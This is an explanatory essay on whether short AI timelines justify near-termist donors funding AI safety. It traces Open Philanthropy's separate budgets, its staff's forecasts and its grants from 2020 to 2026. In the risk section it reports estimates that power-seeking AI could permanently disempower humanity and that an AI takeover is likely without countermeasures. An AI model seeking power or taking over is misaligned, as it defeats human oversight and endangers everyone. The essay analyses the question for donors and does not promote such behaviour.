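# Do short AI timelines make AI risk a priority for donors focused on people alive today?

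## Open Philanthropy's separate budgets and the terms of the dispute

Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder and adviser, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good, but its leaders find several conflicting accounts of "the most good" plausible, so it splits its money among separate budgets. It has paid for work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence from a budget for the long-term future, and for malaria nets from a budget for people who need help now. Critics of this arrangement argue that if AI could kill everyone within a few decades, it threatens the same people the nets protect, so a donor who cares only about those people should fund AI safety too.

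Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. In 2011 the couple met GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities achieve the most per dollar, and this led to a joint project called GiveWell Labs. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell continued to recommend proven health charities to individual donors, while the Labs team could investigate any cause anywhere. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and shortened its name in 2019. The 2025 change of name to Coefficient Giving reflects a shift towards serving many donors, though the organisation's *Who We Are* still describes it as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures. The separate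 budgets continued under the new name, and *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) lists spreading resources across several worldviews among the things that stay the same.

The funders decide the split, with advice from staff. Tuna told an interviewer in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health. She said she came to feel the urgency of AI only as she saw evidence of progress accumulate, and that she feels no less urgency about global health than before.

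### Why Open Philanthropy does not back a single best guess

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive, set out the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Such beliefs mix factual claims, moral values and views about method, which he thought were sometimes very hard to separate.

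His clearest example compares hens with people. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies could spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, $100 buys the equivalent of 10,000 hen-years. A donor who values a hen's year as highly as a person's must then conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as the nets. For someone who values the human year a hundred times as highly, the campaigns still do 100 times as much good, and for someone who thinks hens do not suffer in any way that matters, they do none. The two uses of money are roughly equal only within a narrow range of values for a hen's year. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on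 a moral question that better data about nets or cages cannot answer.

One standard response to this kind of doubt is to maximise expected value. The funder multiplies the good each outcome would do by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and funds the option with the highest total. Karnofsky took this idea seriously because a foundation does not go bankrupt by failing to do good, so it has less reason than an investor to hedge. And if one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right seems to justify giving it the whole budget.

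Karnofsky still rejected that conclusion, partly because of diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal shares of money and ten worldviews to choose from, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Putting all ten shares behind the best one yields 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while putting one share behind each yields 5 + 9 = 14. But if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others, giving it all the money does more good. Karnofsky conceded that a gap of orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns.

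That concession matters a great deal because people who give priority to the far future claim such a gap. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, discussed it in 80,000 Hours' 2021 podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. (80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do good, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.) On the longtermist view, she said, the future is something like 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. Diminishing returns could explain why a funder works on both AI and pandemics within one worldview, but in her opinion they do much less to explain why it keeps more than one worldview.

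The more important part of the case is that the goods may have no common unit. Karnofsky developed this argument in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018). Suppose a donor sees a 10% chance that a hen counts for 1% of a person and a 90% chance that hens count for nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth 0.1% of a person on average, which at the prices above still makes the cage campaigns ten times as good as the nets. Measured in hens, a person has a 10% chance of being worth 100 hens and a 90% chance of being worth an astronomical number, so the average is astronomical and the money goes to people. The two calculations use the same beliefs but lead to opposite recommendations. Karnofsky found the calculation in human lives more intuitive, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing between them, and he thought a similar difficulty arises when a donor weighs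 future generations against people alive today.

Some people prefer conventional charity because they distrust long calculations that rest on guesses. In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy also considered it question-begging to test that distrust with another such calculation and accept the result, however radical.

Karnofsky had other reasons, including a bargain that people with different values might strike before knowing who would end up rich, and the practical value of having staff who know many fields. He thought the policy suited large funders but made little sense for an individual who gives $100,000 a year or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

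### The three budgets

Cotra described two disagreements that between them produce three budgets. The larger one separates longtermists from near-termists.

Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the key one. A town council acts in a longtermist spirit if it pays extra to seal toxic waste for ten thousand years when a cheaper seal would protect everyone now living. The version Cotra described starts from the idea that creating a happy person does good on roughly the same order as saving a life. Future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, especially if humanity settles other star systems, so a donor who accepts this idea should concentrate on keeping such a future possible.

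In practice that means reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Not every existential catastrophe would kill the people alive at the time. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, but a donor who counts only deaths among the living would leave it out. Open Philanthropy used its longtermist budget to fund its work on AI risk and on biosecurity, which includes preparing for pandemics, and efforts to draw more people into safeguarding the long-run future.

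Near-termism is the outlook of donors who aim mainly to help people and animals living now or soon. A typical near-termist donor buys bed nets for the coming rainy season. The outlook is a cluster of attitudes with no single theory behind it. Cotra named doubts about the ethics of creating people, doubts that anyone can do much about existential risk, and a wish for projects where donors can tell whether they are working. She compared longtermist reasoning to a "train going to crazy town" and said near-termists get off a few stops early.

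Near-termists are further divided over animals. Those who focus on humans would fund the charities that GiveWell recommends, or Target Malaria, an ambitious attempt to eradicate malaria. Those who give animals even a small moral weight end up directing most of their effort to farm animals, which far outnumber people and are often very cheap to help. Open Philanthropy funded both kinds of work. It also set aside money for scientific research and for policy causes such as criminal justice reform, partly to gain experience in those fields.

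Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* likens each budget to a different person who has different values and spends a share of the money by their own standards. Karnofsky explained in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* (2021) that staff tend to judge a longtermist grant by how much it raises the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future, and a near-termist grant by how much health or wellbeing it adds. Staff therefore seldom have to compare an AI grant with a malaria grant on the same scale.

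The announcement also split management along the same lines. Karnofsky kept AI and biosecurity, while Alexander Berger, the new co-chief executive, took global health, farm animals, scientific research and criminal justice under the heading "Global Health and Wellbeing". Open Philanthropy stopped calling this work "near-termist" because the word wrongly suggested that the people doing it place no value on future generations.

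### Transformative AI and timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Systems that took over most office and laboratory work would probably meet that standard, but software that only made it more convenient to draft letters and book flights would not. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Cotra illustrated the scale by imagining a world in 2050 as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers.

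AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, usually given as probabilities by date, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Timelines are "short" if they put a substantial chance on arrival within years or a few decades. Someone with short timelines may still think a later date is more likely than not. They may also expect transformative AI to be safe, so the critics' argument needs two further claims, that AI is dangerous and that money can reduce the danger.

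### Near-termism is not a person-affecting view

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so adding happy people does not count as a benefit. For example, the happiness a child would enjoy gives a couple no moral reason to conceive, but once the child exists, its toothache matters as much as anyone's. On this view, human extinction is bad for the people who die, but the absence of happy future generations does not make it worse.

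People often treat near-termism as the person-affecting view put into practice. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the comparison has some merit, but that near-termists at Open Philanthropy were not committed to that view. They valued Target Malaria in part because it would protect children not yet born. In another 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger said the person-affecting view had implications that seemed "totally crazy" to him. He thought that his disagreement with longtermists was much more about how to reason under uncertainty than about what to value.

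Karnofsky's 2018 update offers two ways to define near-termism more precisely, and neither is person-affecting. A funder might count the good that people could in principle observe within about 50 years. Or it might count future generations up to a cap of perhaps 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. A funder who used the cap could treat extinction as far worse than the deaths of the present population alone, but still far less bad than longtermists think it is.

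Confusing the two positions distorts the dispute about AI. A donor who holds a person-affecting view and accepts a low chance of success could give everything to AI safety if the expected number of present lives saved were high enough. A near-termist who cares about future people might give nothing because they think nobody will be able to tell in ten years whether the grants worked. Showing that AI threatens people alive today removes a moral objection to funding AI safety, but it does not resolve that doubt about evidence.

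Open Philanthropy never excluded AI from near-termist giving by definition. In its 2018 update, it called it "a distinct possibility" that some work on global catastrophes could be justified solely by its value to near-termists who focus on humans. It also proposed a separate allocation for "straightforward charity", which would avoid highly exotic or speculative claims, and AI safety would have had difficulty qualifying. The dispute is over whether AI risk belongs in the near-termist budget and, if it does, how much of the division between budgets would remain.

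## What Open Philanthropy's leaders forecast about AI and how the money was divided

The argument for funding AI safety from a near-termist budget starts with forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive, which people at Open Philanthropy had been publishing since 2016. That year, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He relied on discussions with technical advisers, who were AI experts from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours that this forecast was an important part of the case for working on AI risk and for giving it so much of senior staff's attention.

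### Cotra's report on timelines

By 2018, staff had to work out which worldviews and causes would get most of a steep increase in yearly giving, because Tuna and Moskovitz hoped to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Cotra took on AI timelines because she thought they were the most urgent of the factual questions that could change how the budget was divided. She expected checking the advisers' arguments to be fairly simple, but complications kept coming up, and the result was a very long report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020).

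Cotra used the human brain as a rough guide to how much computation was needed to train a transformative system. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match it. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 32, so a brain working at that rate performs about 10²⁴ operations on the way to full maturity. One of Cotra's six "anchors" assumes that the computation needed to train a machine is related to that figure. Another uses the roughly 10⁴¹ operations that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The other four fall between these two, and most start from the amount of data that a neural network comparable to the brain would need.

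She gave each anchor a weight, which produced a probability distribution over the computation required. Then she projected how algorithms would improve, how the price of computing would fall, and how much a company or government would be willing to spend. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the total probability of the requirements that somebody could afford by then. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. The method also assumes that computation is the main obstacle. If the field lacks some essential idea, the forecast dates would be too early.

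The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), reports Cotra's forecast as about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Cotra soon came to think this was too slow. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040, which moved her median 12 years earlier in two years.

Not everyone at Open Philanthropy forecast such dates. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson set the technical details aside and asked how long other ambitious research efforts had taken to succeed. His central estimate was about an 8% chance that by 2036 AI would be able to do virtually any mental task a person can. In 2024, Open Philanthropy published a list of its staff's main writings on AI and said that it had no "institutional view" on the subject and that its staff often disagreed.

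### "The Most Important Century"

In 2021, Karnofsky brought this research together in *Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he broke the argument into three claims. The first is that humanity could eventually become a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation, with many people living as digital simulations. The second is that this could happen quickly if machines did the work of scientists and engineers. Because machines can be copied, progress that might otherwise take 100,000 years could take ten years or even one. The third is that AI capable of this work will probably arrive this century, perhaps well before its end. If all three claims are true, people living this century may determine who controls that future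 civilisation and what it values.

Karnofsky knew this sounded strange, and he spent much of the series arguing that the present is already strange. The world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year for most of human history but has grown by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution. He thought growth at that rate could hardly last another 8,200 years, because the economy would then be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size, or roughly one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore eventually slow, and people today live in a very unusual period.

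Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was making very large decisions about money and talent on the basis of this hypothesis. He commissioned the technical reports and then wrote the series partly because the reasoning behind it had for some time existed mainly in conversations, on whiteboards and in unpublished documents, where sceptics could not examine it.

The claim about when transformative AI will arrive does not depend on the claims about a galactic civilisation, which matter most to longtermists. A donor who does not care about settling the galaxy can still accept a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, when today's schoolchildren will be in their forties.

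### Where timelines stand in late 2026

Forecast dates have moved closer to the present since then, but they still differ widely. The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update's forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

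The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In April and May, it asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

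Differences in definition explain little of that gap, because the AI Futures Project sets the higher standard of skill and still sees a substantial chance of AI reaching it about two decades earlier. Recent experience favours the shorter timelines, though it cannot confirm a date as near as 2028. Berger, now the sole chief executive, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much more accurately than he had. He noted that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or subject experts had expected. Even the panel's dates are soon enough to matter to a donor who cares about people alive today, since most of those people can expect to be living in 2050.

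### How likely is a catastrophe?

Published estimates of the danger are harder to compare than timelines because they refer to different events. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems seeking power will permanently disempower humanity. He multiplied six probabilities, each of them conditional on the ones before:

- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI
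- 80% that people have strong incentives to build it
- 40% that it is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do
- 65% that some such systems seek power and do damage on a very large scale
- 40% that this grows into the disempowerment of all humanity
- 95% that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities of several steps can change the product a lot. His estimates also include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

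*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed a wider group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Here too, respondents gave a single number for outcomes that kill people and outcomes that may not.

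In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about extinction, which it defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave about 3%. These forecasts are closer to what a near-termist needs to know, although they leave out disasters that kill billions without causing extinction.

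Cotra's best-known claim about danger, from 2022, is that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to train the most powerful systems they can by the most straightforward method and take no specific countermeasures. This is not her overall forecast, since companies may take countermeasures.

Carlsmith's later estimate of 10% is more than 25 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Some of the gap comes from the definitions and some from real disagreement. All of these estimates predate the progress of 2025 and 2026. That progress is evidence about how soon the danger might arrive, but it does not by itself show how likely AI is to turn on people.

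### Who led which side

Karnofsky ran the whole organisation from 2017 until 2021, when he kept the longtermist side and Berger took over global health and wellbeing. Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023, and Karnofsky's new position was Director of AI Strategy, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter that autumn. Karnofsky left in April 2024 and later joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

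Berger had not shared Karnofsky's view of AI. In his 2026 letter, he recalled being glad that colleagues worked on it but sceptical that the work was as important or tractable as they thought. He half expected progress to slow each year, but it did not, and by 2026 he regarded continued fast progress as the default.

Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith, who did most of the work on the forecasts, all left in 2025. Berger, who once ran global health, now runs the whole organization. Emily Oehlsen, who took over global health from him in 2023, has since become president and oversees the work on catastrophic risks. Otis Reid leads global health and wellbeing.

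### Grants from 2020 to 2026

The table gives the main published sums in millions of dollars. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

| Year | All giving | Through GiveWell's recommendations | AI risk | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 100 | – | – |
| 2021 | over 400 | 300 | 82 | farm animals 82, biosecurity 25 |
| 2022 | over 650 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | over 750 | 100 | – | – |
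| 2024 | – | 100 | 168 | biosecurity 30 |
| 2025 | over 1,000 | 100 | 351 | biosecurity 65 |
| 2026 | over 2,000 | 1,000 | over 1,000 expected | biosecurity over 150 by September |

These figures mix grants, commitments and forecasts, so the rows do not add up exactly. The GiveWell sums for 2023 to 2025 are equal parts of one three-year commitment. GiveWell's recommendations are only part of the global health work, which also includes medical research, aid policy and a programme against lead poisoning. The comparison has become harder because Open Philanthropy used to publish an overview of all its grants and now shows only selected ones, as a participant in the online discussion *Eric Dalva's quick takes* pointed out.

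Open Philanthropy reported over $400 million in total grants for 2021 (Karnofsky and Berger, *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*) and over $650 million for 2022 (Berger, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*).

Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?* has the fullest breakdown by cause, for 2021. Of the roughly $480 million it lists, global health and development received $137 million, or 28%. AI risk and farm animals received about 17% each. The longtermist causes, which were AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, together received a little under 30%. The article also gives $300 million as the amount that Open Philanthropy accepted from GiveWell's recommendations that year. That is more than the $137 million listed for global health and development, most likely because much of the money went out later.

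Two shocks in 2022 changed the plan. A fall in Meta's share price helped halve the assets available to Open Philanthropy, though it had regained half of the loss by early 2024. Then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of work on catastrophic risks. Berger (2024) explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse more than halved the money they expected the field to receive. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that returns to funding are logarithmic, so halving the money in a field doubles the good done by the next dollar. On that assumption, AI safety and biosecurity grants had become more than twice as valuable at the margin.

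Staff then reviewed the split and advised Tuna and Moskovitz to shift it further towards catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year and planned to double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it found good enough grants. It also renamed the "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". Berger said the new name better reflected the view that risks from AI and biology are not only long-term issues. Open Philanthropy had accepted a central part of its critics' case but still kept the two portfolios separate.

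Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field more than doubled from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Grants for technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million to $157 million. An outside estimate in the *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's total for AI safety in 2025 at about $400 million, more than six times the total for Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder on its list.

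### The surge of 2026

Coefficient Giving did not cut global health funding to make room for AI. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), it raised its yearly support for GiveWell to a sum it expected to be a little over 10% of its 2026 giving. Seven months later, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a far larger figure. The increase nearly doubles the total Coefficient Giving had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Coefficient Giving calls it a "one-off surge" and attributes it mainly to the prospect of much more money from Good Ventures and other donors, and secondarily to advances in AI.

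AI spending is rising too. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI that year, roughly three times its 2025 level. It had committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. In March Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because his staff might spend their time building new organisations that could absorb more money later.

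Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is the $160 million it approved for Resolution, a new organisation that does research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Its largest grant of any kind is $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving is paying $212 million of that, and GiveWell is paying the rest.

The journalist Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put the organisation's expected giving for the year at $2 billion. That looks low, because Berger told him in the same interview that spending so far in 2026 was already more than twice the 2025 total. The sums announced for AI, biosecurity and GiveWell also come to over $2.1 billion, excluding farm animals and scientific research. On these figures, AI and GiveWell's recommendations each receive somewhat under half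 of the total, compared with about a third for AI and about a tenth for GiveWell's recommendations in 2025.

None of these announcements sets a fixed percentage for AI. When Open Philanthropy changed its name, it turned its focus areas into separate funds that outside donors can choose among, including the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million in 2025, and their preferences now also affect how the money is divided.

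A small part of the near-termist money has begun to go to AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call for proposals on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. The programme will fund research and policy work on the risks and benefits of AI for people in low- and middle-income countries. It aims to ensure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, which is a different goal from preventing extinction. The sum is at most 3% of the year's allocation to GiveWell.

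### The tension between the forecasts and the grants

From 2016 onwards, senior people at Open Philanthropy published forecasts of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and by 2022 one of them estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2040. They also thought transformative AI might be catastrophic. Over the same years, Open Philanthropy committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, and in 2026 it committed another $1 billion.

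The division of labour accounts for part of this. Karnofsky and Cotra wrote the forecasts, while Berger, who doubted them, oversaw the global health grants from 2021. But Karnofsky was in sole charge when the organisation gave $100 million through GiveWell in 2020, four years after his first forecast. The tension has also continued without the people who first caused it. Berger no longer has his earlier doubts, and according to the July 2026 announcement of the $1 billion, AI "may be transformative in the coming years", although he and Reid have different timelines.

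The leaders' forecasts would contradict how the money was divided only if the leaders also believed that AI grants save more present lives per dollar than malaria nets do, and that the near-termist budget is only for saving present lives. Their forecasts of dates don't show that they held either belief.

It is also unclear how much AI safety has lost to global health. Dalva called the $1 billion for GiveWell a bad decision, but one participant in the discussion was much less opposed to it if the money did not come at the expense of other causes. Berger acknowledged in March 2026 that the organisation still faced some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". For its AI work, however, Coefficient Giving says the main limit is staff time. A staff shortage had held it back before, and in March 2024 Berger admitted that the organisation had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic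 risks. Its grants in that area had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them had only doubled. As long as staff time is the main limit, moving money from global health would not buy much more AI safety work in the same year, though the funder could save the money for later or spend some of it on hiring.

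## The argument that AI risk threatens people now alive

A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive does not tell a donor where to send money. Critics of Open Philanthropy's separate budgets get from one to the other in six steps:

1. Transformative AI is likely to arrive within the lifetimes of most people now alive.
2. It has a real chance of killing most of them.
3. Near-termists count those deaths in full.
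4. More money for AI safety lowers that chance, at a cost per present life saved that rivals the best global health work.
5. The near-termist budget should therefore fund AI safety.
6. The division between the budgets therefore no longer tracks a difference in what to fund.

Steps 1 and 2 are predictions, and the published forecasts support step 1 much better than step 2. Step 3 is about what near-termists value, and step 4 is about what donations can achieve.

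The argument leaves out future generations, whose huge numbers are usually central to the case for reducing existential risk. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an example of the usual reasoning in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. A donor with $4,500 can save a child from malaria, or can give the money to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would bring a hundred quadrillion good lives, the second option is worth ten lives in expectation, compared with one for the first.

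If we count only the eight billion people alive now, the second donation saves less than a millionth of a life. To match the donation that saves a child, it would have to cut the risk by about one in eight billion, over a million times more than Thornley supposed. A near-termist can therefore favour AI safety only if the danger is large, near and fairly cheap to reduce. Short timelines mean the danger is near, but they don't establish that it is large or fairly cheap to reduce.

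### Who made the argument

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Gregory Lewis, 2018) considers the question for people who doubt that creating a happy life is as good as extending one. The argument became popular in 2022, when effective altruists were increasingly presenting their work to the public as longtermism and some of them thought this was a mistake.

Neel Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, proposed a shorter introduction to effective altruism that focuses on existential risk ("x-risk"). He thought that at least a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within his lifetime, or at least a 0.1% chance of engineered pandemics doing so, was enough to justify most of what effective altruists recommend. He put the chance for AI at 10–20%. Nanda worked full-time on AI safety, but he was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view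 that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. He also gave living people priority over people in the distant future, and he thought these disagreements with longtermists made almost no difference to what he should do.

Scott Alexander made the same case in April 2022, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He took Cotra's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and concluded that, for any reader under about 50, AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought it odd to open a conversation about that danger by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

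Alexander also asked whether longtermists and "thoughtful short-termists" ever reach different conclusions, and answered that they rarely do in practice. He gave a hypothetical exception in which a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to a short-termist, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. But nobody can offer the first option, and Alexander doubted that real choices are so evenly balanced, partly because of a calculation of what donated dollars achieve. He thought that people who give to other causes are mostly dividing their money among several moral views, and have seldom calculated that those causes do more good.

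The journalist Matthew Yglesias brought the point to a wider audience later that year in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. He imagined a researcher who, while studying bed nets, discovers a new malaria parasite that will very probably wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people alive today. She would need to convince people that the parasite exists, but she would not need to convert them to the philosophy that led her to study bed nets. Yglesias thought AI was similar, in that the prediction is controversial but almost everyone already accepts the value judgement.

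The analogy works well for a danger that is very likely to kill everyone. If the chance is only 1% or 5%, a donor has to ask how much of the danger a gift would remove and what else the money could do. None of these writers set out to answer those questions, because they were mostly discussing how to persuade newcomers. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes an even more minimal argument in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He argues that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will build something humanity might not survive, the danger calls for urgent investigation and precautions. A near-termist can agree and still think that others already fund both at the right level.

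Readers of Nanda's post raised this objection at once. One replied that a problem's importance is not enough reason to work on it without a good plan for reducing it, and that people in the field disagree about whether most safety research reduces the danger at all. Nanda acknowledged that a reasonable person could accept his claims and still consider factory farming or global poverty a bigger problem, though he would disagree.

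Some people accept that AI is dangerous but do not make reducing the risk their priority. Sanjay (2023) looked for such people in *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe). One near-termist with technical skills put the chance of extinction from AI at 1–5% over 30 years and calculated that lowering the risk from 2.0000% to 1.9999% would avert 8,000 deaths in expectation. This person still expected to do more good over a career in other ways, mainly because they suspected that most technical safety work speeds AI up and so might bring extinction closer. They also wanted to serve the poor and did not want to risk a life's work on something that might turn out useless. This near-termist therefore rejects the argument at step 4, and another participant in the discussion thought that people who reject longtermism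 generally do the same.

### From one good grant to the whole budget

Even if AI safety grants save present lives more cheaply than bed nets, separate budgets could still serve a purpose, because step 5 is about where a near-termist should give next, while step 6 is about all of the money.

AI safety can merit part of the near-termist budget without making a separate budget pointless. Suppose, for illustration, that the budget is $1 billion, nets save a life for $4,500 however many the donor buys, and other donors already spend $500 million on AI safety. Suppose also that returns to AI safety are logarithmic, as Open Philanthropy assumes by default, so the cost of saving one more life doubles whenever total spending doubles. If AI safety now saves the life of someone alive today for $3,000, that cost will reach $4,500 once total spending reaches $750 million, so the near-termist should move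 $250 million to AI safety and keep $750 million for nets. If AI safety now saves such a life for $1,000, it remains the better buy until total spending reaches $2.25 billion. The near-termist should then move the whole budget to AI safety, which makes a separate budget pointless.

The critics must therefore also assume that AI safety is the best use of every dollar in the near-termist budget, even after counting everything that longtermists and other donors will spend on it anyway. One reader of Nanda's post expected about $100 billion to go towards reducing existential risk over the next century whatever he did, so he saw his own efforts as adding to that sum. The critics must also assume that AI safety is a better use of the money than farm animal welfare, which near-termist donors also support.

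Yglesias had a related doubt about ranking causes at all. He took AI risk seriously, but he thought a sixth or seventh column on it would help nobody, so he wrote more about pandemics, where he had specific policies to recommend. He also gave 10% of his subscription revenue to GiveWell's fund, which in his view took nothing away from AI safety. He had never seen anyone claim to need another $75 million for a plan with a high chance of averting extinction, and he was fairly sure that such a person would get the money. A large funder faces harder trade-offs than a columnist does, but it is still fair to ask critics of near-termist giving which AI work goes undone because a donor bought bed nets.

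Merging the budgets also makes sense only if both kinds of donor would choose the same AI grants. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. At today's population, the first war would kill roughly 7.9 billion people and the second about 80 million more, so a near-termist who counts deaths would consider the second about 1% worse. A longtermist would consider it far worse, because survivors of the first war could rebuild. Readers of Alexander's post pointed out that longtermists therefore have much more reason to fund refuges and plans to restart civilisation. Longtermists also want to reduce existential risk permanently, whereas a near-termist may be content if it stays low during the lifetimes of people now alive.

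These differences still exist for AI, but they are probably smaller than for pandemics, since a refuge offers little protection against a hostile AI that controls the world. Nanda guessed that work on nearer-term disasters might be 3 to 30 times less efficient, by a longtermist's standards, than work aimed directly at existential risk. He considered that gap modest, but a foundation that turned down grants for being three times less cost-effective than others would consider it large.

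### MacAskill's reply

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, replied to Alexander in the comments under the post. He agreed that global catastrophes matter enormously even to people who care only about the next 20 years. He said "maybe" near-termists and longtermists agree about what to do, though he personally doubted it. He thought any agreement was "a very fragile state of affairs" because it could end when more money reached the field or the evidence changed.

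More broadly, he advised promoting goals rather than the means that currently serve them. People who hear that they should eat less meat for their health may swap beef for chicken, which is worse for animals because the same amount of meat requires many more chickens. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to a useful source of clean energy. Similarly, someone who supports AI safety only to stay alive may abandon it when circumstances change. If AI progress slowed for ten years and the danger receded, a longtermist would look for the next best way to protect the future, but people who had only wanted to stay alive might do anything. Some might even decide that they would personally benefit from faster AI.

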